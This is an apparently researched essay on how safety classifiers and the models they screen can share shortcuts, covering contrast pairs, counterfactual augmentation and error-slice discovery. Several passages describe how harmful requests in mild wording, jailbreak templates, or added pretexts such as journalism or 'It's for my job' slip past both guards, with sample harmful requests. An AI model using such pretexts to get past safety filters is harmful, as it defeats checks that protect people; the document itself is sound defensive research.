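Testing for missed harm requires pairs in which neither text sounds alarming. Replacing "obscure" with "disclose" makes the earlier request about obscuring haircuts in asset evaluations harmless. A classifier and a model that both rely on violent words to detect harm would let both versions through.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, created many pairs like this. They took harmful requests from 31 public datasets and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite each one as a real person might type it, along with a harmless twin. One harmful request asks which printer can make convincing £20 notes at home, and its twin asks the same about stage money. They also put both halves of a pair inside the same jailbreak template, using 257 public templates and four ways of encoding the text. A classifier that flagged every prompt with a template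 as harmful would get exactly half of those prompts right.

Wu and Wei built the contrast pairs because the labels in many publicly available safety datasets can be read from the words alone, and probes came close to a perfect score on some after only 32 training examples. However, they trained their probes on pairs from the same source as the test pairs. The scores are therefore in-distribution, and a probe could have learned some habit of Claude's that distinguishes the two members of a pair. Wu and Wei reduced this risk by tracking words that kept appearing on one side and using them on the other side in later pairs. That should remove most single-word cues, but not necessarily combinations of words.

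Image guards have a similar test set. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made 1,510 pairs by taking unsafe photographs from an existing dataset, LlavaGuard, and using an image editor to remove whatever made each one unsafe. They asked general-purpose models that read images and text to apply a written safety policy. GPT-4o's accuracy was 63.1%, and no model reached 76%. The most common error was to call both images in a pair safe.

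Accuracy on individual images can hide how few pairs a model gets right. InternVL3 14B, an open model, was right on 57.9% of the images but caught only 20.9% of the unsafe ones, so it can't have got more than 21% of the pairs wholly right. It seems to have called almost everything safe, which may be excessive leniency rather than a shortcut. Helbling and colleagues checked several models at other thresholds and found that the pairs were generally still harder than ordinary LlavaGuard images.

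Nearly all of the drop in accuracy on the pairs came from the unsafe images, which nobody had edited. GPT-4o, for example, caught 46.2% of LlavaGuard's unsafe images but only 39.2% of those in the pairs. The published rates imply that most of the eight models did as well on the edited, safe images as on LlavaGuard's own safe images, so the edits don't seem to have made the pairs harder. The unsafe images in the pairs were probably harder because an image with one small, removable problem is harder to recognise as unsafe. A builder who compares contrast-set scores with ordinary test scores should therefore report the original and edited examples separately.

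### When the pairs are faulty

An edit can change more than the writer intends. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) pairs a request for instructions to make a bomb with one for instructions to make a cake. The pair keeps the sentence structure fixed, so it would expose a classifier that treats any command with that structure as harmful. But the alarming word changes along with the harm, so a classifier that relies on alarming words would label both requests correctly and go undetected.

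Edits can also leave artefacts. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 pairs that researchers generated with Claude Opus 4.6. They told it not to put protective phrases in the harmless prompts, such as a request to explain how to prevent a crime, because models recognised those phrases as safe and almost never refused prompts that contained them. With more ambiguous wording, models refused about 18% to 20% of the harmless prompts. If the phrases had stayed in, a classifier could have passed the test by detecting them.

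Automatic editing is unreliable as well. In SafetyPairs, an automatic check rejected 72% of the edited images, and the researchers then rejected 23% of the rest. Gardner and colleagues advise against automating edits that change the label, because in most cases a program could make them only if it could already do the task being tested.

The problem is worse if the model that writes the pairs has the shortcut under test. Suppose the builder asks a language model to make "How do I kill a person?" harmless, and it replies with "How do I end a person's life?" The violent word is gone, but the request is still harmful. If the builder accepts the model's rewrite as harmless, the shortcut classifier matches both labels and the intended classifier matches only one, so the test gives the shortcut classifier a higher score. A model that relies on violent words is also unlikely to write harmful requests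 without them.

Builders sometimes use one model in several roles. *Membrane* (2026) used the same model to generate harmless counterparts for HarmBench requests, attack the system and judge the results, although people also checked the pairs. For a test of two systems, the writer and the labeller should at least be different from the screened model and from the model on which the classifier is built. Human checks matter most for the mild, harmful texts. The checkers should see each text alone, which Karne's checkers did not.

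Very small edits can also produce prompts that nobody would type. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a company's report on its own guard, describes training pairs that are less closely matched. The harmless prompt in each pair keeps the topic and alarming vocabulary of the harmful one but has a realistic purpose, such as journalism or medical care. Such prompts are closer to real traffic, but the two prompts differ in more ways, so it is harder to tell what caused a change in the answer.

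### How often would the shortcut matter?

A builder can write enough pairs for a useful test in a few days. If 300 suitable pairs produce no joint change, she can be 95% confident that joint changes occur in less than about 1% of pairs of that kind. Writing 300 pairs would take 5 to 15 hours at one to three minutes per edit, plus time for checking.

However, the rate on her pairs doesn't tell her how many harmful requests will get past both systems in deployment. In the earlier calculation, each system missed 90% of conflict cases, and both missed 81% of them. A paired test can estimate that 81%, but to get the overall rate of joint misses, she has to multiply it by c, the share of harmful requests that are conflict cases. The paired test gives the same result whether c is 0.01% or 20%, because she chose how many conflict cases to include.

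Even the 81% may not hold for the conflict cases that users send, because those written for a test can be harder or easier. In Joshi and colleagues' sentence-pair experiments, for example, models did much worse on conflict cases written to expose the shortcut than on those in the ordinary test data.

To estimate c, the builder needs harmful requests from real traffic. She mostly knows about the ones that the classifier flagged or the model refused, and these probably include too few conflict cases. She would have to pay people to read a random sample of user messages, and where harmful requests are rare, they would read thousands of harmless messages for each harmful one they found.

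## Does counterfactual augmentation remove a shared shortcut?

A builder can also use edited pairs for counterfactual augmentation, which means adding copies of training examples, edited just enough to reverse the label, so that cues the edits don't change no longer predict the label. This can weaken a known shortcut in the classifier, the screened model or both. But the edits can also introduce new shortcuts, and two systems trained on the same edits may share them.

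In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried the method on film reviews and on sentence pairs from SNLI. They paid online workers to rewrite positive reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. Each rewritten review had to fit its new label and stay coherent, and the workers were to make no unnecessary changes. One worker turned the "worst" scene in a sports film into the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The team then trained classifiers on both versions of each review.

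Revising a film review took about five minutes and cost $0.65. At those rates, revising all 86,759 items in WildGuard's training set would take about 7,200 hours and cost about $56,000, although many prompts are much shorter than a film review.

### How the edits change the counts

Suppose a corpus has 500 harmful texts, all with violent words, and 500 harmless texts, all without them. Editors revise some texts to reverse their labels but don't add or remove violent words, so every revised text is a conflict case. The builder trains on both the originals and the revisions.

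| Texts revised | Harmful share of texts with violent words | Harmful share of texts without violent words |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| A fifth of each group | 83% | 17% |
| All the harmful texts, none of the harmless ones | 50% | 0% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

Revising every text makes the violent words useless as a cue. Revising only a fifth of each group adds 100 harmless texts with violent words to the 500 harmful ones, so 83% of the texts with those words (500 of 600) are still harmful.

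Even this partial revision gives the intended classifier an advantage in training, because it gets all 1,200 training texts right while the shortcut classifier now gets 200 wrong. But violent words are still good evidence of harm, so a classifier may continue to rely on them if harm itself is hard to detect.

A builder who mainly wants fewer false alarms might revise only the harmful texts, as in the third row. Violent words then no longer predict harm, but every text without them is still harmless. A classifier could learn to pass any text without violent words, including the request about obscuring haircuts. To prevent such misses, editors also have to turn harmless texts in mild language into harmful ones.

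### What the editors leave alone and what they change

Augmentation weakens every feature that the editors leave alone, including real signs of harm. Suppose they turn "How do I kill a person without anyone noticing?" into "How do I kill a Python process without anyone noticing? It's for my job." If they revise every text in the same way, reversing the changes to make harmless texts harmful, the counts might look like this:

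| Feature | Sign of harm? | What editors do | Harmful share before | Harmful share after |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Violent verb | Only in context | Leave it alone | 100% | 50% |
| Wish to avoid notice | Often | Leave it alone | 100% | 50% |
| Human target | Often | Change it | 100% | 100% |
| "It's for my job" | No | Add it to texts they make harmless | – | 0% |

After augmentation, neither the violent verb nor the wish to avoid notice predicts the label. The human target still does, because the editors change it every time. The editors also habitually mention a job, which creates a new shortcut that a user could exploit by adding the same sentence about a job to a harmful request.

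Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed this problem in a simple linear model. Training recovers the ideal model, which ignores spurious features, when editors change all the real features and nothing else. If they change only some, the model can't distinguish the remaining real features from spurious ones. Joshi and He prove that incomplete edits can produce a worse model than no edits, for example when the edited features carry less than half of the real signal.

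Using many editors should help because they make different changes. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the same review to two workers, only about a quarter of the places that either worker changed were changed by both.

Revised texts may also have a recognisable style. Kaushik and colleagues worried that a classifier might treat revised and original texts differently, so they trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals. It was right 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the fully revised corpus above, a classifier could label texts that look original as harmful when they contain violent words, and reverse that rule for texts that look revised. It would label a text correctly whenever it identified the text's origin correctly, so 77.3% accuracy on origin would give 77.3% accuracy on harm. After deployment, most messages would look original, so the classifier would still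 rely on violent words.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues found clear gains off-distribution. They trained BERT on about 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half revised, and tested both versions on film reviews and on text from three other sources:

| Training reviews | Original film reviews | Revised film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
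| All original | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| Half revised | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

Adding the revised reviews lowered BERT's score by 1.7 points on the original film reviews but raised it by 3.6 to 5.1 points on the three outside sources. Across five types of classifier and those three sources, augmentation helped in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also removed some obvious shortcuts. Simple classifiers had treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one, but the workers rarely changed these words, so the words stopped predicting the label.

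The results for sentence pairs were less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa-base on 8,300 of Kaushik's original and revised pairs, then on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. Both versions did about equally well on MNLI, which draws on more varied sources. Adding the revised pairs to the 1,700 originals helped, but so would adding the same number of new pairs, and they note that writing a new pair seems to take about as long as editing one.

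Augmentation hurt performance in one test, where Huang and colleagues used sentence pairs with the phrase "and false is not true" added. The phrase doesn't change the correct answer, but it exposes models that treat negation as a sign of contradiction. The augmented model did worse than the one trained on ordinary pairs, and even did worse than one trained on only the 1,700 original pairs.

Low variety in the edits may explain both results. The augmented set had about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set, because each revision repeats most of its original. Joshi and He found that the edits also strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, presumably because inserting "not" is an easy way to make a sentence false. On MNLI pairs where negation did not mean contradiction, training with the edits gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for the same amount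 of ordinary data.

They also grouped the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Compared with training on ordinary data, training on edits that insert words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered accuracy on edits that change negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. With the amount of data fixed, adding more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI. Augmentation beat ordinary data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data seem to have covered more of the features a model needs.

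These studies may disagree because their tasks differ. A few opinion words often decide whether a review is positive, so an editor who changes them has changed most of what determines the label. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on numbers, places, actions or grammar, and an edit usually changes only one of these. Judging whether a prompt is harmful seems closer to the second task, since harm can depend on the target, the purpose, the level of detail or a combination of these.

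### Hate speech and sexism

Content moderation provides more relevant evidence. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained BERT to detect positive sentiment, sexism and hate speech. For each task, they compared a version trained on original data with one trained on the same amount of data including human edits. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs:

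| Task | Held-out: original data | Held-out: with edits | Other dataset: original data | Other dataset: with edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment | 89% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Sexism | 84% | 81% | 56% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 98% | 93% | 63% | 66% |

The edits lowered the held-out score and raised the off-distribution score in all three tasks, so a builder who chose between the two versions by held-out score would always pick the one that did worse off-distribution. But the off-distribution gains were small for sentiment and hate speech, and the score for sexism was still poor at 66%.

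Here too, the kind of edit affected performance. In the sexism data, 79% of the edits changed a gender word. For example, one editor replaced "females" with "AI" in a sentence about who should commentate on sport. The researchers found that these edits, which directly change what the classifier is meant to detect, generally improved performance more than indirect ones such as adding a negation.

But these edits also strengthen the link between gender words and sexism. If removing "females" makes a text harmless, a classifier can learn that mentioning women is a sign of sexism. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, using harmful and harmless posts that contain gender or identity words. When the training data included edited texts, BERT's false alarm rate for sexism rose from 16% to 37%, while the share of sexist posts it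 missed fell from 64% to 33%. For hate speech, false alarms rose from 36% to 43% and misses fell from 44% to 24%.

Some of this change seems to come from a lower threshold for flagging, since the classifiers flagged more posts of both kinds. But macro F1 also rose, from 57% to 65% for sexism and from 60% to 65% for hate speech, so the edits did more than lower the threshold.

On HateCheck, the edits cut the hate speech classifier's false alarms from 24% to 8% and its misses from 35% to 13%. The researchers suggest this was because over half the hate speech edits changed emotional words, which taught BERT not to flag sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims." Training on edits to identity words alone produced many more false alarms on HateCheck than training on a mixture of edits. This fits Joshi and He's finding that variety matters more than the number of edits.

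### Can a language model write the edits?

Language models are much cheaper than human editors, but their edits often fail to reverse the label. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared edits by humans, ChatGPT and two smaller models, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, by training RoBERTa on each set and testing it on several outside datasets for sexism and hate speech. Human edits worked best for hate speech, followed closely by ChatGPT's. For sexism, a mixture of human and model edits worked best. The edits by Flan-T5 and Polyjuice were much less useful.

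The main reason seems to be wrong labels. The team assumed, without checking, that every model-generated edit had reversed the label. In one example, Polyjuice changed a sentence about disliking female engineering teachers into one about disliking "female managers teachers," which is just as sexist. Polyjuice's developers had reported that its edits failed to reverse the label 40% to 63% of the time, depending on the task.

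Failures like these would damage a safety corpus. Suppose a model revises the 500 harmful texts with violent words and 40% of the revisions are still harmful. The corpus then contains 700 harmful texts with violent words, and 200 of them, or 29%, are labeled "harmless". Judged by the recorded labels, the shortcut appears to be gone, because half the texts with violent words are labeled "harmless", but the classifier has also learned to pass some harmful texts.

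Newer methods fail less often. *iFlip* (2026) gives a language model feedback on its edits and lets it try again. On average, the resulting edits reversed the label nearly twice as often as edits from models that had one attempt, but they also became longer.

Contrast sets need small edits, but training data may benefit more from longer, more varied ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, which produced more natural and varied text. In some settings, training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than training on minimal edits made by humans.

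### Paired training data for guard models

Among recent guards, *HaloGuard 1.0* uses this approach most systematically. Its training corpus includes about 156,000 harmless prompts that a language model wrote as counterparts to harmful ones. Each reuses the harmful prompt's alarming vocabulary where possible, but for one of nine fixed legitimate purposes, such as journalism, history, law or medicine.

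HaloGuard's developers report an average F1 of 90.9% over seven benchmarks for the smaller of their two guards, compared with 87.0% for the best of eight competing guards. But HaloGuard differs from the others in its base model and most of its training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the pairs contributed. Its largest leads, of seven to eight points, were on ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set, and the developers had modeled the style of their own prompts on training examples from both datasets. That doesn't fully explain the lead on WildGuard's test set, because WildGuard was trained on the same source and scored seven points lower.

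The pairs mainly target false alarms. They teach a guard that alarming words can be harmless, as in the third row of the first table, but not that mild words can be harmful. Other parts of the corpus, such as harmful requests disguised with role-play or indirect wording, may teach this.

The nine fixed purposes could also become a shortcut. If only harmless prompts mention journalism, a guard can learn to pass anything that claims to be for an article. The developers reduced this risk by adding pretexts, such as a claim to be doing research, to both harmful and harmless prompts. They had already seen a similar problem in an early version, where they translated only the harmful prompts. The guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. To correct this, they translated harmless prompts too.

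Feng and colleagues found that the guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data were less sensitive to refusal wording. These guards are not examples of counterfactual augmentation, because none of the safe responses added to that data is nearly identical to a harmful response.

### Repairing a shortcut and diagnosing one

Augmentation can remove a shortcut without changing the held-out score. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 19,000 original film reviews, with and without 1,700 revised ones. Adding the revised reviews left accuracy on original reviews at 93.2% but raised accuracy on revised reviews from 88.3% to 93.9%. For a much simpler word-count classifier, accuracy on original reviews stayed at 87.8%, while accuracy on revised reviews rose from 60.9% to 76.2%.

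An unchanged held-out score is therefore no evidence that the edits failed or that the classifier never had a shortcut. A lower score is also ambiguous, because the classifier may have lost a shortcut that worked on the test, or the edits may have made the training data less varied.

To diagnose a shortcut, the builder can train one version of the classifier with the edits and another with the same number of ordinary examples, then compare them on conflict cases. The conflict cases should come from editors who didn't work on the training edits, because a classifier trained on revised texts may do better on similar texts just by learning their style. The builder should also train each version with several seeds, because the seed alone can change these scores greatly, as it did in McCoy and colleagues' experiment.

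If the version trained with the edits catches many more harmful requests in mild language without raising more false alarms, the version trained without them was probably relying on violent words. If the two do equally well, the builder learns less. Perhaps neither relies on those words, or the edits were too few or too similar to remove the shortcut.

### When both systems train on the same edits

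The hate speech and sexism studies tested classifiers alone, so they can't show how augmentation affects joint misses. In the earlier example, fixing the classifier was enough to remove the excess joint misses, even if the screened model kept its shortcut. The company might also want to fix the model, and the cheapest way would be to use the same augmented data for both.

As before, 20% of harmful requests use mild language, and each system misses 90% of these and 2% of the rest. Suppose augmentation lowers the 90% to 30%. But the editors made texts harmless by giving them a journalistic purpose, so any system trained on their edits now misses 90% of harmful requests that claim to be for an article, which are another 10% of the total. In the last row of the table, the model trains instead on edits by a second team, which used fiction rather than journalism. A further 10% of harmful requests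 claim to be for a story. The two systems fail independently within each group.

| Systems trained on edits | Classifier misses | Model misses | Joint misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 19.6% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Classifier only | 16.4% | 19.6% | 5.6% |
| Both, with the same edits | 16.4% | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| Both, with different edits | 16.4% | 16.4% | 2.2% |

Compared with augmenting only the classifier, augmenting both systems with the same edits improves the model's own performance but nearly doubles the joint misses. The old shortcut causes fewer joint misses than before, but the two systems now share a new one. When the edits differ, each system usually catches the requests that exploit the other's new shortcut.

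These numbers are invented, and the order of the middle two rows depends on how common the journalistic pretext is. If that pretext appeared in fewer than about 4.5% of harmful requests, augmenting both systems with the same edits would be better than augmenting only the classifier. But people trying to get past the filter would look for a pretext that works and use it more once they found it.

A held-out test drawn from the augmented corpus would miss the new shortcut, because every text in it with a journalistic purpose is harmless. To look for the shortcut, the builder could have a separate group of editors write harmful requests with each purpose used in the harmless revisions. The builder would keep these requests out of both systems' training and count how many both systems miss.

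## Can automated slice discovery find a shortcut nobody has named?

A builder who writes a contrast set must already suspect a cue, and her training edits may introduce cues she doesn't suspect. Automated slice discovery doesn't require anyone to suspect a cue first. It searches a model's errors for groups of similar examples, called slices, which a person can then read to work out what went wrong. If a safety classifier relies on violent words, the harmful requests in mild language form a slice, and a program could in principle find it before anyone suspected that mild language mattered. But the program needs labelled examples of those requests, and a held-out test usually has too few.

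### What counts as an error slice

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define an error slice by two conditions. For a classifier f with loss ℓ, a subset A of the data must satisfy

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | A] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε,

where ε is a margin that the builder chooses. With an overall error rate of 8% and a margin of 10 percentage points, a slice needs an error rate above 18%. The examples in A must also be coherent, meaning that they share something a person can recognise. Without this second condition, the set of all the classifier's errors would qualify, since its error rate is 100%.

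Conflict cases can meet both conditions. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these models relied on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. In *LADDER* (2024), an error slice is by definition the part of a class that lacks an attribute the model relies on. For a classifier that relies on violent words, that slice is the harmful requests that contain no violent words.

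### How Domino works

Domino, a method from Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps. It first turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar examples. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to produce similar embeddings for a photograph and a phrase that describes it.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats each example as a member of one of several groups. Each group has its own typical embeddings, correct labels and predictions. Domino chooses the groups to maximise

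Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where i runs over the examples and j over the groups, z is the embedding, y the correct label and ŷ the prediction. If γ were zero, Domino would group examples by similarity alone. A larger γ favours groups with the same kind of error, so that missed harmful requests, for instance, end up apart from false alarms.

In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common label, which removes what the slice shares with the rest of its class. For a slice of harmful requests about finance, the result should be closer to "finance" than to "harmful request". Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result.

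The team tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a model and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. The slices were rare in the training data, had many wrong labels, or went against a correlation between the label and some other attribute. Domino recovered 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The team reports that Domino produced a slice's exact name in 35% of settings, but they tested naming only on photographs. There, Domino ranked the name or a synonym first for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of correlation slices and 39.0% of slices with wrong labels.

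Correlation slices are the closest to shortcuts, and on those in photographs Domino's mixture model did worse than a simple baseline that groups examples by correct label and prediction. For a safety classifier, this baseline would put all the missed harmful requests in one group. When one shortcut causes most of the errors, that group may already consist mostly of conflict cases, so splitting it further would add little.

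These settings also had far more conflict cases than a safety corpus might. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. If the label and the other attribute are each present in half the examples, they disagree in 10% of cases even at a correlation of 0.8. That is a hundred times the 0.1% in the earlier held-out test example.

### A method for text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) introduces Edisa, a similar method for text. It also fits a mixture model, but replaces the correct label with the difference between that label and the classifier's predicted probability. A harmful request that the classifier scores at 0.01 therefore counts as a worse error than one it scores at 0.49.

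The team tested Edisa on nine text datasets, including three sets of online comments labelled for toxicity. They fitted it to labelled data and used it to predict which new, unlabelled examples a model would get wrong. With BERT-large, an average of 63% of the examples Edisa picked were errors, compared with 51% for Domino. Picking the examples on which the model was least confident also gave 51%.

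Edisa did worse with ELECTRA, a stronger language model. The team suggests that ELECTRA made too few errors in the labelled data for Edisa to learn from. They recommend a labelled set at least twice the size of the data Edisa will search.

The team behind Edisa explains a slice by comparing how often each of 38 features, such as negation or a mention of religion, occurs inside and outside it. In a separate test, they took errors that shared one known feature, mixed them with random examples, and checked how well each method grouped the errors. Edisa's average F1 was 29%, hardly better than Domino's 28%.

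Each method takes its explanations from a list, Domino from its phrases and Edisa from its 38 features, so neither can name a shortcut that isn't on its list. A person can still read the slice and recognise something new.

### Compactness and concepts

Domino encourages coherent slices only indirectly, through its grouping. Yu and colleagues' method makes coherence part of what it maximises. It links each example to its nearest neighbours, judged by their embeddings, and calls a slice compact if its members have many links to one another. It then gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

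Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

with a limit on the total weight. Here i and j both run over the examples, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards errors and the second rewards compactness, while λ sets the balance between them. The examples with the largest weights form the slice.

Yu and colleagues compared the two methods in 886 of the public settings that came out of the Domino project. The table shows the average share of the ten highest-ranked examples that belonged to the known slice:

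| Type of slice | Domino | Yu and colleagues' method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correlation | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |

The new method was better on all three types, but it too did worst on correlation slices.

Yu and colleagues also tried it on a toxicity classifier. The classifier recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall, 56.1% of those in the slice that Domino found, and only 25.2% of those in the slice that their method found. They asked ChatGPT to compare ten comments from their slice with ten drawn from all the toxic comments, then read the comments themselves. Most of those in their slice expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups. They conclude that the classifier tends to treat such comments as harmless even when they are toxic.

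This may be a real shortcut, and nobody had specified it in advance. But the team inferred it from comments in the slice, so they would need to test the classifier on other toxic comments with the same attitude to confirm it.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, try to tie the explanation more closely to the model. They use concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size, and then predict the label from those concepts. Their method changes the predicted concepts one at a time to find those with the most influence on the misclassified examples. It then groups the errors by these concepts and reports the concepts that best explain each group.

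On four image datasets, CB-SLICE nearly always recovered known slices more accurately than earlier methods. One dataset contains photos of land birds and water birds, usually against matching backgrounds. On this dataset, 78% or 83% of CB-SLICE's ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the known slices, depending on how the team trained the model, compared with 72% or 62% for Domino, an earlier method. Of all the examples in CB-SLICE's matching slices, an average of 70% to 76% belonged to the known slices, compared with 17% to 24% for Domino.

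However, someone has to supply the list of concepts and, usually, label the training examples with them. For a safety classifier, the method could identify "mild language" only if that were already on the list. It can show that a known concept matters in an unexpected way, but it is less suited to finding a shortcut that nobody has named.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can tell from a slice where a model fails. They trained an image model to detect objects in everyday photographs and recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each student looked at 12 sets of 20 photographs, with the model's errors marked, and described a group of photographs on which the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Some sets came from Domino and some from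 PlaneSpot, a similar tool. The rest were random samples of the model's errors.

The team then collected up to 40 photographs matching each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object overall. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 51% were correct.

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
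|---|---:|---:|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Of the two tools, only Domino had a statistically significant lead over random errors. The improvement is useful, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on its slices were still wrong. Three students saw each slice, and all three described the same group for only 25% of the slices from both tools combined.

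Students were no more likely to form a correct hypothesis when a slice looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two tools. So if a builder reads 20 missed requests and sees an obvious common theme, that theme may not be why the classifier missed them.

### A bad cluster in an ordinary group

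Johnson and colleagues argue that because these tools look for errors, they may pick out the worst examples from a group on which the model does no worse than usual. Suppose a test set contains 200 harmful requests about finance. The classifier misses 20 of them, or 10%, the same rate as for other harmful requests. A tool could put the 20 misses in one slice because they have similar embeddings and the same kind of error. The builder would see a slice made up entirely of financial requests that the classifier got wrong. She might then spend weeks collecting financial examples to fix a weakness that doesn't exist.

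To avoid this, she has to test the classifier on all 200 requests, including the 180 it caught. They can be hard to find, because a search for obvious words will miss some. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a builder who suspects that a toxicity classifier makes more mistakes on comments related to Muslims. A search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. The paper's tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to decide whether each example fits a description. It needs that description first, so it can check a hypothesis but not suggest one.

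*GH-ESD* (2025), a method for image models that locate objects, generates hypotheses about where a model fails and tests each one statistically.

Even a correct hypothesis may be incomplete. In Konforti and colleagues' bird photographs, a watery background only partly explains why the model misclassified land birds, since it correctly classified about 80% of the land birds on water. Many of its mistakes also involved the bird's size, because 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Likewise, a safety classifier might miss harmful requests in mild language mainly when they are also part of a story. Once a hypothesis passes the check, the builder can use edited pairs to find out which of these features changes the verdict.

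### Why a held-out test leaves little to cluster

These methods find patterns in errors, and they need correct labels to identify those errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume the labelled data come from the same distribution as the training data. If the labelled data contain no conflict cases, the shortcut causes no errors, so the method cannot find it. It will group the classifier's other errors instead, and the builder may believe she has searched for shortcuts and found none.

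A few conflict cases hardly help a slice discovery method find the shortcut. If 0.1% of 5,000 examples are conflict cases, there are only five. If 8% of the examples are mislabelled, as in the check of WildGuard's prompt labels, there are about 400 labelling mistakes, and the method would be more likely to find a pattern in those than in the five conflict cases. Researchers also score these methods on a list of ten examples, which five conflict cases can't fill.

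One way to get more errors is to make the model worse. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) describes a method called FACTS, which first strengthens the correlations a model relies on and then clusters the data. A classifier that followed violent words in only half of the conflict cases might then follow them in all of them, which would raise the number of useful errors in the example from two or three to five. FACTS can't create conflict cases that are missing from the data.

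The builder therefore needs new data from deployment, labelled by people or by another source that doesn't have the shortcut. Otherwise, the labels could hide the errors she wants to cluster.

### Clustering joint misses

Slice discovery normally examines one model. To look for a shared shortcut, the builder can run the classifier and the screened model on the same labelled harmful requests and define a joint loss that is 1 if both let a request through and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues' method accepts any loss, so she can use this one directly. Domino would need a small change, replacing the label and prediction for each request with one of four outcomes: both systems stop it, only the classifier does, only the model does, or neither does.

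Using joint misses also removes many irrelevant errors. Suppose 1% of 10,000 harmful requests are conflict cases for a shortcut that both systems share. As in the earlier calculation, each system misses 90% of conflict cases and 2% of the rest, and the two fail independently within each group.

| Kind of request | Missed by the classifier | Missed by both systems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conflict cases | 90 | 81 |
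| Other harmful requests | 198 | 4 |

Conflict cases are 31% of the classifier's misses but 95% of the joint misses. There are only 85 joint misses, so the builder could read them all without clustering. Clustering becomes useful when there are hundreds of joint misses with several causes, including wrong labels and requests that are hard for any system.

The choice of embedding could decide whether the method finds the shortcut. Harmful requests in mild language may have nothing in common except the absence of violent words. An embedding that mainly reflects topic would separate requests about fraud, burglary and poison. The classifier's activations might group them together, because a model that relies on a cue probably represents it. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, embeddings from a separate model generally worked much better than the classifier's activations, but the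 gap was far smaller for correlation slices. The builder could try both kinds of embedding and the screened model's activations.

If she finds a promising group, she can ask annotators whether other requests belong to it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to ask fewer of these questions by choosing the examples a program is least certain about. The researchers used comments labelled for toxicity and tried to recover groups that people had already defined. For several groups, 2% to 10% of the available answers were enough for competitive accuracy.

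But some groups were harder to recover. With one simple classifier, a few hundred answers were enough to identify comments about women or Christians. For comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree" or "sad", even nearly 1,000 answers made little difference. The team suggests that groups with a shared vocabulary are easier to identify. If so, requests whose only common feature is a lack of certain words may be hard to find.

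### Finding joint misses in real traffic

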